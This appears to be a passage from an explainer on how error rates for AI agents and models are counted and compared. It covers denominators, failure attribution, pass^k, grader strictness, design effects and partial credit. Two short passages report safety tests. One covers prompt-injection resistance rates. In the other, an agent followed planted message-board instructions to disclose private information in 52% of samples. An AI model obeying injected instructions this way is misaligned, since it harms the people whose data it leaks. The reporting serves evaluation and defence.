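The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had experts mark the errors in 148 agent records containing 1,987 spans, which are logged units of activity such as one call to a model or a tool. The experts found 841 errors. At least one error appeared in 29% of the spans and 97% of the records. The paper also breaks the figures down by type of task, with slightly different totals:

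| | Research questions | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 118 | 31 |
| Spans | 977 | 1,010 |
| Errors | 579 | 256 |
| Errors per record | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Errors per 100 spans | 59 | 25 |

The software agent made more errors per job but fewer per span, so an agent with long records can look much better when errors are counted per span. The figures don't show which agent is more reliable, because the two used different models and the researchers gave the software agent extra restrictions to provoke errors.

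Agents with similar error rates per action can also complete very different shares of their trials. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.98 tool errors in 11.05 tool calls per trial, and MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 0.99 in 5.56. Both rates are about 18%, but GPT-5.4 completed 65% of its trials and MiniMax-M2.5 completed 0.2%. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lower error rate per message, with 3.9 tool errors per 100 messages compared with 6.6 for GPT-5.4.

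One reason is that agents can recover from errors. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs by coding agents using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Signs of error, such as error messages, appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). The agents responded to at least one such sign before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

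Counting steps also gives odd results after an unrecoverable error. Agents that gave up took a median of 2 more steps, while those that kept repairing the wrong problem took 21. If every later step counts as a defect, the persistent agent has about ten times as many defects from one original error. If only the original error counts, the persistent agent gets the lower error rate, because its useless repairs add to the total number of steps.

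Even a sensible rule for combining steps can give an agent no credit for recovering from an error. By default, the system that Madvil and colleagues built for their company, Deepchecks, fails a whole record if any part fails. The travel agent's record would fail because of step 4, whatever the agent did at step 17. The system also offers more lenient rules, such as ignoring tool errors or failing a record only when a minimum share of its parts fail.

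### Finding the step that mattered

A grader could count only the errors that caused a failure. Researchers call the search for these errors failure attribution, but they differ on which errors to look for. *FALAT* (2026) looks for a decisive error, meaning one that, if corrected, would have let the task succeed. Zhang and colleagues look for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was still uncorrected at the end. The misread date in the travel example meets neither definition, because the agent corrected it. The stray email meets both if the checker tests for it.

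*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead traces a failure to its origin, the earliest departure from the right course that led to the failure. This can come before the decisive step. Zhao and colleagues mark three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. In one run, an agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2, and the command failed without an error message. By step 6 the agent had committed to building a website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23. Across 1,184 failed runs, the median steps for the three points were about 7, 12 and 16.

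Several steps may fit the same definition. *DeFA* (2026) describes a run in which one agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another used the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the resulting count. Both the system and the human annotators chose step 16. When correcting any of several steps would have saved a run, the system picks the one that most directly explains the failure.

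Annotators for Who&When, a widely used test of failure attribution, must choose one responsible agent and one step for each failed run, according to *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). If several agents made mistakes, annotators choose the one whose mistake was most serious, and the rules allow "some subjectivity". This is useful for deciding where to start debugging, but it means the number of defects always equals the number of failed runs.

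*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes MAST, another project from 2025, as a list of 14 failure modes drawn from more than 1,600 records of agents working in teams. Harry's formula for the resistor uses both the modes and the number of chances for each to occur, and MAST supplies only the modes.

Annotators agree fairly well on shorter records and much less on long ones. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on which agent was responsible for a failure and 0.64 on which step. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 for identifying the earliest decisive error in coding records. Its annotators tested whether the faulty step had contributed to the failure by replacing it with a correct one and letting the agent continue, though a successful rerun doesn't prove that the step was the only cause.

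Zhao and colleagues report kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for their main labels. Their annotators began with the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have raised agreement.

The records in *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps. When two annotators independently examined a record, they chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Agreement on the responsible role, such as the planner or the agent booking accommodation, was higher, at 66.1%. The researchers settled disagreements and removed unclear cases before publishing one answer per record, so the published labels look more certain than the first judgments were.

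Models also disagree about the root causes of failures. *ReCast* (2026) had three models each name the root cause of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766, only two agreed on 346, and people had to review the other 384.

Models find the right step less than a third of the time when measured against the published answers in *LongRCA Bench*. On a sample of 200 records, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 17% of the time when it read each record in one go, and 30% with a method that first collects the relevant steps and earlier instructions. The best score with any model was 31.5%. People agreed with each other only about 40% of the time, so some of these misses may be defensible.

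Results on *TRAIL* depend heavily on how the judge works. In 2025, the best model correctly identified both the location and type of only 11% of errors, averaged over the two kinds of task. Madvil and colleagues repeated the test in 2026. When GPT-5.4 read the whole record at once, 29% of the spans it flagged in the research tasks and 7% in the software tasks contained a marked error. When their system had the same model judge spans separately, those figures rose to 82% and 86%.

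These percentages cover the errors a judge reports but not those it misses, so a cautious judge could score well by flagging only the obvious ones. They should also be compared with picking spans at random. About 39% of the research spans and 19% of the software spans contain errors, so random picks would have beaten GPT-5.4's first attempt on both.

### Messages and conversations

A grader can judge one message in a conversation, every message or the whole exchange. OpenAI's August 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 uses the first two methods. Its standard safety tests check whether the model's final response breaks a policy. For long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, the card reports the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy.

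If the earlier conversation is fixed, judging the final response gives every model the same defect opportunities. But this method can't show whether a model would have let the conversation reach that point, or what it would have said on the way. In the simulated conversations, the user's replies depend on what the model says, so the defect opportunities depend partly on the model.

The two kinds of test can give different results. On the standard self-harm test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% and the previous ChatGPT model 93.7%. In the simulated conversations, Sol scored 90.1% and the older model 96.7%, so the share of messages that broke the policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI found no such increase in online experiments with users and is investigating the difference. It designed both tests to be hard, so their rates don't apply to ordinary use.

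The share of messages that break the policy doesn't show how many conversations contain a violation. Suppose the test had 100 conversations with ten messages each from the model. At Sol's rate, 99 of the 1,000 messages would break the policy, and they could all be in ten conversations or spread over 99. Harmless messages also lower the rate, so one dangerous reply counts for less in a long conversation than in a short one. One such reply may be enough to hurt a user at risk of self-harm, which is a good reason to also report the share of conversations with at least one violation.

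Li and colleagues checked the language model that plays the user in their tests and reported its errors per message and per conversation. Automatic judges found that 6.3% of its 19,390 follow-up messages made important unsupported claims or contradicted the available evidence. At least one such message appeared in 9.8% of the 9,157 conversations. Two people who reviewed 60 of the flagged messages confirmed only about half, so both rates are probably too high. The remaining errors still affect grading, because an agent may fail a task after relying on something the simulated user made up.

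### One success, or twenty

Agents often get different results when they repeat a task, so evaluators run several trials and report one of three figures:

- pass@1 is the average share of trials that succeed.
- pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds.
- pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* trials succeed.

τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^*k* in 2024. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and its trials are independent, then

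pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

The evaluator calculates these for each task and then averages over the tasks. The order matters because two agents with the same average can behave very differently. For example, agent A might always complete eight of ten tasks and never complete the other two, while agent B has an 80% chance of completing each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
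| Average success (pass@1) | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 80% | 17% |

Agent A is better for someone who can learn which tasks to give it. Agent B is better for someone who can run it many times and recognise a correct result, for example by testing code. Retrying is less attractive when each attempt changes something outside the test. Evaluators reset the database between trials, but a company that retries a refund may pay it twice.

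Pass^*k* is hard to estimate reliably from a few trials. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials and has an estimated pass^8 of 2.2%. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight trials contains only successes. This method is correct on average, but its estimates vary widely, since nine successes would give 20% and ten would give 100%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 16.8%. That method is steadier, but its estimates are too high on average.

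Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of their 507 tasks. The last two columns below follow from their counts of the tasks each model never completed and the tasks it always completed.

| Model | Average success | Succeeded at least once in 20 | Succeeded all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
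| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by one point in average success. Kimi-K3 completed more tasks at least once than any other model, but GPT-6 Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it completed on every attempt. GPT-5.4 nearly ties with Claude Opus 5 in average success but reliably completes about half as many tasks.

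For most models, the published pass^20 figure is higher than the share of tasks with 20 successes in 20 runs. GPT-5.4's published figure, for example, is 30.6%. Li and colleagues calculate pass^20 by raising each task's success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes still counts 36% as much as a task with 20. Claude Opus 5's published figure exactly equals its share of tasks with 20 successes, so it may have been calculated differently.

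A small gap between pass@*k* and pass^*k* can mean that a model fails consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 54% of one group of tasks at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times. On another group of 18 tasks, it failed every attempt, so the gap was zero.

### Likely success and recorded success

All these figures depend on someone being able to tell whether a trial succeeded. For an agent that uses websites, the evidence is often a list of actions and a few screenshots, which may not be enough to tell. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, show how much an agent's lead can depend on how a judge handles these unclear cases.

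The experiment used saved runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the same 300 web tasks. A judge model, Astra, received the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the last screenshot. In one version, it had to predict whether the agent had succeeded and choose the more likely answer when the record left doubt. In the other, it had to determine whether the record supported success. Both versions used the same runs, evidence and criteria for success.

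| | Qwen | Claude | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success is likely | 18.33% | 26.67% | 8.33 points |
| The record supports success | 13.17% | 14.50% | 1.33 points |

Claude stayed ahead but lost most of its lead. The 95% interval for the reduction runs from 3.67 to 10.50 points, so chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it. The reduction persisted when the instructions were reworded, but it was smaller in other set-ups. With Astra and up to two earlier screenshots added, the lead fell from 7.00 to 3.33 points. With only the last screenshot, it fell from 6.00 to 4.83 using Sonnet 4.5 and from 9.50 to 7.50 using Kimi K2.5. The intervals for the Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 reductions include zero.

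The stricter question groups runs that clearly failed with runs whose outcome can't be determined from the record. Wang and colleagues therefore also let Astra mark a run as unresolved.

| Astra's verdict | Qwen | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The record supports success | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| The record supports failure | 74.3% | 62.5% |
| Unresolved | 12.7% | 23.2% |

Claude's lead over Qwen in supported successes was again 1.33 points, compared with 8.17 when Astra predicted the outcome in the same batch. But Claude had far fewer demonstrated failures and nearly twice as many unresolved runs. If all the unresolved runs were successes, Claude would lead by 11.8 points. If only Claude's were, it would lead by 24.5, and if only Qwen's were, Claude would trail by 11.4.

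An unresolved run resembles a passive opportunity in manufacturing, such as the stationery printer's unchecked requirements, which all counted as passes. Asking graders whether the record supports success instead counts unresolved runs against the success rate, as if they were failures. Asking which outcome is likelier makes graders guess what the record doesn't show. Leaving unresolved runs out gives success rates of 14.9% and 18.6%, but only for runs with clear records, which may not be typical. Reporting the shares of successful, failed and unresolved runs avoids having to choose how to count the unresolved ones.

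Missing evidence can hide or create differences between agents' results. One task asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. Claude clicked the right product, and Qwen clicked the second product in the first row. The record didn't show where each product was on the page, so Astra predicted success for both but found support for neither. When the researchers added the saved page layout, only Claude passed under both questions.

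In another task, the agents had to order a "Development Laptop (PC)", but the confirmation named a Dell XPS 13. Even when the researchers showed Astra which button Qwen had clicked, Astra predicted that Qwen had bought the wrong item and that only Claude had succeeded. The shop's page showed that both names referred to the same laptop. When the researchers added that page, Astra predicted that both agents had succeeded, and Claude's lead on the task disappeared. Astra also needed the configuration each agent had ordered to find that the record supported success.

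If people disagree about what success means, more evidence won't produce a single correct figure for one agent's lead over another. On the same 300 pairs, Claude led Qwen by 10.67 points when human experts assessed the results, but by only 0.67 points under the benchmarks' own automatic checks. Astra's predictions gave a lead close to the human one, and its stricter judgments gave one close to the automatic one, but a close match on the lead can hide large errors in the scores. The stricter judgments were 6.50 points below the automatic checks for Qwen and 5.83 below for Claude, and these errors nearly cancelled out, leaving the lead off by 0.67 points. When the researchers corrected each agent's score separately, both scores became more accurate, but the error in the lead grew to 6.89 points.

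Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the definition of success first and then estimating the lead directly. People label both agents' runs on a random sample of tasks, and the model judges all the tasks. The estimate is

Lead = *H* + *b* × (*J* − *j*)

where *H* is the lead in the human labels for the sample, *J* is the judge's lead on all the tasks, *j* is its lead on the sample, and *b* measures how closely the judge's results follow the human ones from task to task. Suppose people find a lead of 14 points in the sample, the judge finds 12 there and 8.33 overall, and *b* is 0.5. The sample was probably somewhat kind to Claude, so the estimate falls to 14 + 0.5 × (8.33 − 12), or 12.2 points.

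With 50 labelled pairs, this method reduced the mean squared error by 17% to 37% compared with using the human labels alone. It identified the leading agent in 48% to 62% of samples, up from 41%. But 100 labelled runs were often too few to establish which agent was ahead, even though the true lead by the human standard was more than ten points.

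## Converting error rates between small and large units

Someone who knows how often an agent gets a single step wrong may want to know how often it will get a whole task wrong. The usual conversion is the formula behind a circuit board's yield, which assumes that each of *n* opportunities fails independently with probability *p*:

Chance of a flawless unit = (1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will therefore get through 100 steps without a mistake only 36.6% of the time.

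| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Converting from small units to large ones magnifies small differences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The average rate of resisting these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That is a gain of less than four points, but if 100 attacks were independent, the chance of resisting them all would rise from 2% to 81%. Real attacks aren't independent, since an attacker who finds wording that works will use it again.

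### Fifty false claims in a hundred responses

Suppose a model writes 100 responses with ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are false. The error rate is 5% per claim, or an average of half an error per response. The number of defective responses depends on how the errors are distributed among the responses.

| Where the false claims fall | Defective responses |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same response | 50 |
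| Independently of one another | About 40 |
| Moderately clustered | About 20 |
| Ten at a time | 5 |

The first and last rows are the limits. Fifty false claims can make at most 50 responses defective, and at least five, because no response contains more than ten claims. In general, if every unit has *n* opportunities and the defect rate per opportunity is *p*, the share of defective units lies between *p* and *np* (or 100%, if *np* is larger). The independence formula gives 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%.

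The third row assumes a correlation of 0.3 between the verdicts on any two claims in the same response, so if one claim is false, the chance that another in that response is false rises from 5% to 33.5%. The figure of 20 comes from the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which each response has its own error rate.

Errors cluster in this way partly because one mistake leads to others. A model that gets the strength of a paracetamol tablet wrong will then get the doses wrong. Errors also cluster where a model has little information, so it will make many mistakes in a biography of an obscure politician and few in one of someone better documented. If five responses in 100 are worthless and the rest are perfect, the user needs a way to spot the bad ones, but if every second response has one error, someone has to check them all.

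The formula overestimates the error rate for the larger unit in two sets of figures from agent research. In *TRAIL*, 29% of the logged spans contained an error, and the average record had 13.4 spans. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts that 99% of records would contain an error, and 97% did. In the simulated users that Li and colleagues checked, judges flagged 6.3% of messages, with about 2.1 messages per conversation. The formula predicts a flagged message in 12.9% of conversations, but the actual share was 9.8%. Variation in the length of records and conversations explains part of each gap, and the rest suggests mild clustering.

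### OpenAI's two hallucination rates

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates for both claims and whole responses from the same test. OpenAI gave four models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response and checked them for errors. The last column below is an estimate from OpenAI's figures.

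| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Errors per response (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |

By share of incorrect claims, o3 was slightly better than GPT-4o. By share of responses with a major incorrect claim, it was worse.

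The number of claims is one possible explanation. If 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, its 7.7 correct claims per response were the other 87.3%, so it made about 8.8 claims per response, of which 1.12 were wrong. The same calculation gives 7.8 claims and 1.01 errors for GPT-4o. So o3 made about 11% more errors per response, despite a slightly lower error rate, because it made one more claim. This estimate assumes that OpenAI pooled all the claims rather than averaging the error rates of individual responses.

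However, the standard for a defect changes with the unit. A claim counts as incorrect if it has a minor or major error, but a response counts as defective only if it has a major one. So o3 may also have done worse on responses because more of its errors were major, or because its major errors were spread over more responses. The published figures don't separate these explanations.

The response figures also look low because they count only major errors. If o3's errors fell independently, about 70% of its responses would contain an error, compared with the 22% that contained a major one. Clustering may explain some of that gap, but most of it is probably due to minor errors. At least about a fifth of o3's errors were major, since every 100 responses contained about 112 errors, and 22 of those responses had at least one major error each.

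No fixed factor converts between the claim error rate and the response error rate. The response rate is 1.7 times the claim rate for o3, 1.6 times for GPT-4o, 1.2 times for gpt-5-main and 1.1 times for gpt-5-thinking.

### Two sizes for the same improvement

Developers often report improvements as percentages, which depend on the unit as much as error rates do. The table compares four new OpenAI models with their predecessors.

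| New model and predecessor | Reduction in incorrect claims | Reduction in defective responses | Error that makes a response defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking and o3 | 65% | 78% | Major |
| gpt-5-main and GPT-4o | 26% | 44% | Major |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | 33% | 18% | Any |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | 23% | 3% | Any |

The first two rows come from the production test, and the last two from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI gave both figures when it introduced GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the figures for GPT-5.5 and attributes the gap between 23% and 3% to that model's tendency to make more claims per response.

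There would be a gap even without the extra claims, because a response with several errors is still defective after it loses one. As an invented example, suppose the older model makes 20 claims per response and 10% are false. If the errors are independent, 87.8% of its responses contain an error. If the new model lowers the claim error rate to 7.7%, a 23% reduction, the share of defective responses falls to 79.9%, a reduction of only 9%. If the new model also makes 24 claims per response, the share is 85.4%, which is 3% lower than the older model's. A user could therefore receive more accurate claims and see almost no change in how often a response contains an error.

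OpenAI says that GPT-5.5's claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct", which leaves some doubt about what the 23% measures. If 70% of the older model's claims were correct, a literal 23% increase would bring that to 86% and cut the errors by more than half. The table assumes that OpenAI meant 23% fewer incorrect claims, the kind of wording it used for the GPT-5.4 result.

In the two 2025 comparisons, the response figure improved more than the claim figure. That can't happen if errors are independent and the standard and the number of claims stay the same. The GPT-5 models wrote fewer claims, which explains part of the difference. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the claim error rate fell by 65%, while errors per response fell by about 70%. The response figure, which counts only major errors, fell by 78%, so either a smaller share of gpt-5-thinking's errors were major or its major errors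 were more concentrated in a few responses.

OpenAI has since used the same standard for both units. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) counts claims that contain any factual error and responses that contain at least one such error. It uses three sets of deliberately difficult prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. These rates are therefore not comparable with those from the 2025 production test.

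The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has the same design. OpenAI reports that, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets, while Luna reduced them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% on the others. The announcement, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), uses the larger unit and reports that responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna on financial, medical and legal prompts. Shorter answers may account for some of this, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error. OpenAI also tuned Sol to leave out unneeded detail, and its HealthBench answers were about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's. Having fewer chances for error benefits a reader who didn't need the missing facts.

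For its other recent models, OpenAI pairs the response rate with a different measure. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the September card for GPT-6 Astra both use conversations in which users had flagged an error. They record whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. The July version of Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and also repeated fewer of the flagged ones.

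Each conversation has one opportunity, the flagged error, which exists before the new model writes anything, so extra claims can't lower the error rate. But earlier models' failures determined which opportunities OpenAI tested, so a new model that makes just as many mistakes in different places would repeat fewer of the old ones.

### Do small errors doom long tasks?

The independence formula is the basis of a well-known argument that language models can't handle long tasks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented a version of it in talks in 2023. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a chance *e* of making the answer incorrect, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Others make the same argument about an agent's steps.

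The argument needs three premises:

- Every step is equally likely to go wrong.
- An error at one step doesn't change the odds at another.
- The agent never recovers from an error.

The third premise matters most. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error. The chance of finishing 100 steps without a lasting error rises from 36.6% to 90.5%.

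Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered from errors in 71% of successful coding runs. Because agents can recover, the formula can fail badly, as it does on the office tasks that Li and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.5 had the same error rate per tool call, but GPT-5.4 made twice as many calls, so the formula gives it an 11% chance of an error-free trial, compared with 34% for MiniMax-M2.5. Yet GPT-5.4 completed 65% of its trials and MiniMax-M2.5 almost none. The formula ranks the two models in the wrong order because a failed call often does no lasting harm, and because an agent can fail a task without any failed calls by leaving out something the task required.

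Better support for exponential decline comes from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord used results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The agents' success rates fell with task length roughly as they would if each minute of human work carried the same chance of failure. An agent then has a half-life *T*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and for a task of length *t*

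Chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of 9 minutes and 99% on tasks of 52 seconds. Someone who needs high reliability could trust this agent only with very short tasks.

The opportunity here is a minute of a person's working time, because METR measures tasks by that time. This unit doesn't depend on how the agent's software divides the work into steps, so it avoids one of the problems with counting steps. It also means that Ord's result doesn't support the third premise. An agent that makes many errors and repairs most of them can still have a constant rate of unrepaired errors, and only those affect the success rate. The fit is also approximate, and it compares different tasks at each length, so long tasks may differ from short ones in other ways. Ord noted that people's success rates in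 the data fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant error rate would predict, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

Even if the exponential pattern holds, it doesn't set a limit on task length. Halving the failure rate per minute doubles the half-life, and newer models complete much longer tasks than those in Ord's data. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about steps. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln *q* steps without an error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

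Their experiments also show the first two premises failing in a way that makes matters worse. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The models had the plan and all the information they needed, so the test measured only whether they could keep carrying out the plan. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier answers, and the model then made more errors of its own. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

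An error can make later ones more likely, but a good agent can undo errors before they matter. An evaluator can't tell from the error rate for one step which effect is stronger, so finding the success rate on long tasks requires testing long tasks.

### A million steps without an error

Some developers accept the formula and try to make the error rate per step low enough that a long task can still succeed. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues describe a system called MAKER in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). It solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

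MAKER gives each move to fresh copies of a language model, which see the current position and a known strategy. The copies vote until one move is *k* votes ahead of any other. If each vote is wrong with probability *e*, the votes are independent, and there is only one wrong move to choose, then

Chance of accepting a wrong move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *e*)/*e*)^*k*)

Suppose 0.2% of votes are wrong. Without voting, the model would make about 2,000 wrong moves in a million-move puzzle. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 8 in a billion, and the chance of any wrong move in the whole puzzle is less than 1%.

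In MAKER, an opportunity is one accepted move, and a defect is an accepted move that is wrong. The puzzle fixes the number of moves, so the researchers couldn't improve the rate by dividing the work more finely. "Zero errors" applies only to accepted moves, and individual votes could still be wrong. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, the system's own planning module sets the denominator of the 3.4 defects per million. The two claims also differ more than they seem to. At 3.4 wrong moves per million, MAKER would have had about a 3% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error.

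Voting removes only the errors that differ from one vote to the next. If most copies of the model choose the same wrong move at one position in 100,000, the vote will usually select that move, and a million-move puzzle would contain about ten such positions. MAKER's success shows that this didn't happen with Hanoi, where a simple rule gives the right move at every position. In most office work, someone has to decide what the steps are, and several answers to one step may be acceptable. The Hanoi result therefore shows that a long chain of model calls can be reliable when the steps are known in advance, but it gives little idea of how often an agent would choose the right steps.

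### Error bars for clustered claims

An error bar shows how far a measured rate might be from the true rate by chance in sampling. The standard calculation assumes that the items are independent. Claims from the same response aren't, so 1,000 claims from 100 responses carry less information than 1,000 claims from 1,000 responses.

Let *v* be the variance of a single verdict, which is *p*(1 − *p*), and *r* the correlation between two verdicts in the same response. The variance of the number of false claims in a response with *m* claims is the sum of the *m* variances and the *m*(*m* − 1) covariances:

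*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* = *mv* × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With independent claims it would be only *mv*. The extra factor is what survey statisticians call the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With ten claims per response and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. Dividing 1,000 claims by 3.7 gives an effective sample of about 270. If 5% of the claims are false, the usual 95% interval is about 3.6% to 6.4%, and the corrected interval is about 2.4% to 7.6%.

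Splitting the responses more finely doesn't help much. Twenty claims per response would double the sample to 2,000 claims, but the design effect would rise to 6.7 and the effective sample would be only 299. Using 200 responses with ten claims each also yields 2,000 claims, with an effective sample of 541. The effective sample from 100 responses can't exceed 100/*r*, or 333 here, no matter how many claims a program finds in them.

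An evaluator can use the bootstrap to get an error bar without guessing *r*. The evaluator draws responses at random from the sample, with replacement, keeping all of each response's claims together, then calculates the error rate and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the resulting error rates gives the error bar, which accounts for any clustering within responses. Drawing individual claims instead would break up the clusters and make the error bar too narrow.

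The grader can add to the clustering. In another test for the GPT-5 card, OpenAI had o3 list the relevant claims in each response and then check them in groups of ten. Each copy of the grader saw the original prompt, the response and its group of claims. If a copy misreads the response or finds a bad source, it may get several verdicts in its group wrong for the same reason.

Given these corrections, the claim-level comparison of o3 and GPT-4o is weak evidence of a difference between the models. Their rates differ by 0.2 points. With a separate sample for each model, an evaluator would need about 220,000 independent claims per model, or some 27,000 responses, for that gap to equal two standard errors. If the correlation between claims within a response were 0.3, the evaluator would need about 86,000 responses per model. The response-level gap of 1.4 points would require only about 7,000.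 Giving both models the same prompts would reduce all these numbers, because some of the chance variation would cancel out. But the grader and the human reviewers also disagreed about a quarter of the claims they both judged. OpenAI found that the grader was more often right, but a gap of 0.2 points could still easily come from grader error.

Repeated trials by an agent have the same problem. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks, for 10,140 trials per model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 45.6% of the tasks and failed every time on 29%, which implies a correlation of at least 0.7 between its trials on the same task. The design effect is then at least 14, so the 10,140 trials estimate Astra's success rate on other such tasks about as precisely as 700 trials on 700 different tasks would. The repeated trials still help measure how consistent the model is on each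 task, which pass^*k* requires.

### Agents that read each other's messages

The bootstrap works if the responses are independent, even though the claims within each response aren't. This is usually a fair assumption for a chatbot that answers strangers' questions, but it can fail for agents that read each other's messages.

For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tested how agents respond to bad messages. Each agent had a browsing task but no internet connection. It had only a simulated message board, where the testers had planted instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI designed the test to provoke such behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use, but Sol's result suggests that one agent's bad message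 could lead others to misbehave.

The independence formula treats each agent's defect rate as fixed, but in a team one agent's defect could raise the rate for the others. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore poorly predict the rate in a team, however many agents the evaluator tests.

The error bars change too, because the whole team becomes the cluster. Suppose the correlation between any two agents in a team of 100 is only 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the team provides about as much information as nine independent agents. To narrow the error bars, an evaluator would have to run more separate teams.

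## Partial credit

An evaluator who has checked every opportunity in a response knows whether it is flawless without using a formula to estimate this. But on hard tasks most responses fail some checks, and the evaluator has to decide how much credit to give those responses. On one legal test, the same trials score 0.17% or 29% depending on that decision.

### Five rules, one set of results

Suppose the pharmacist's paracetamol leaflet must state the daily limit, warn about other products that contain paracetamol, use plain language and fit on one page. Two models write four leaflets each. Two of model A's leaflets meet all four requirements, and the other two omit both the limit and the warning. All of model B's leaflets are full of jargon but meet the other three requirements.

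In the formulas below, a unit has *n* checks and passes *k* of them.

| Rule | Score for one unit | Assumption about an incomplete output |
|---|---|---|
| All-pass | 1 if *k* = *n*, otherwise 0 | It is worthless |
| Proportional | *k* / *n* | Each requirement it meets has the same value, whatever else is missing |
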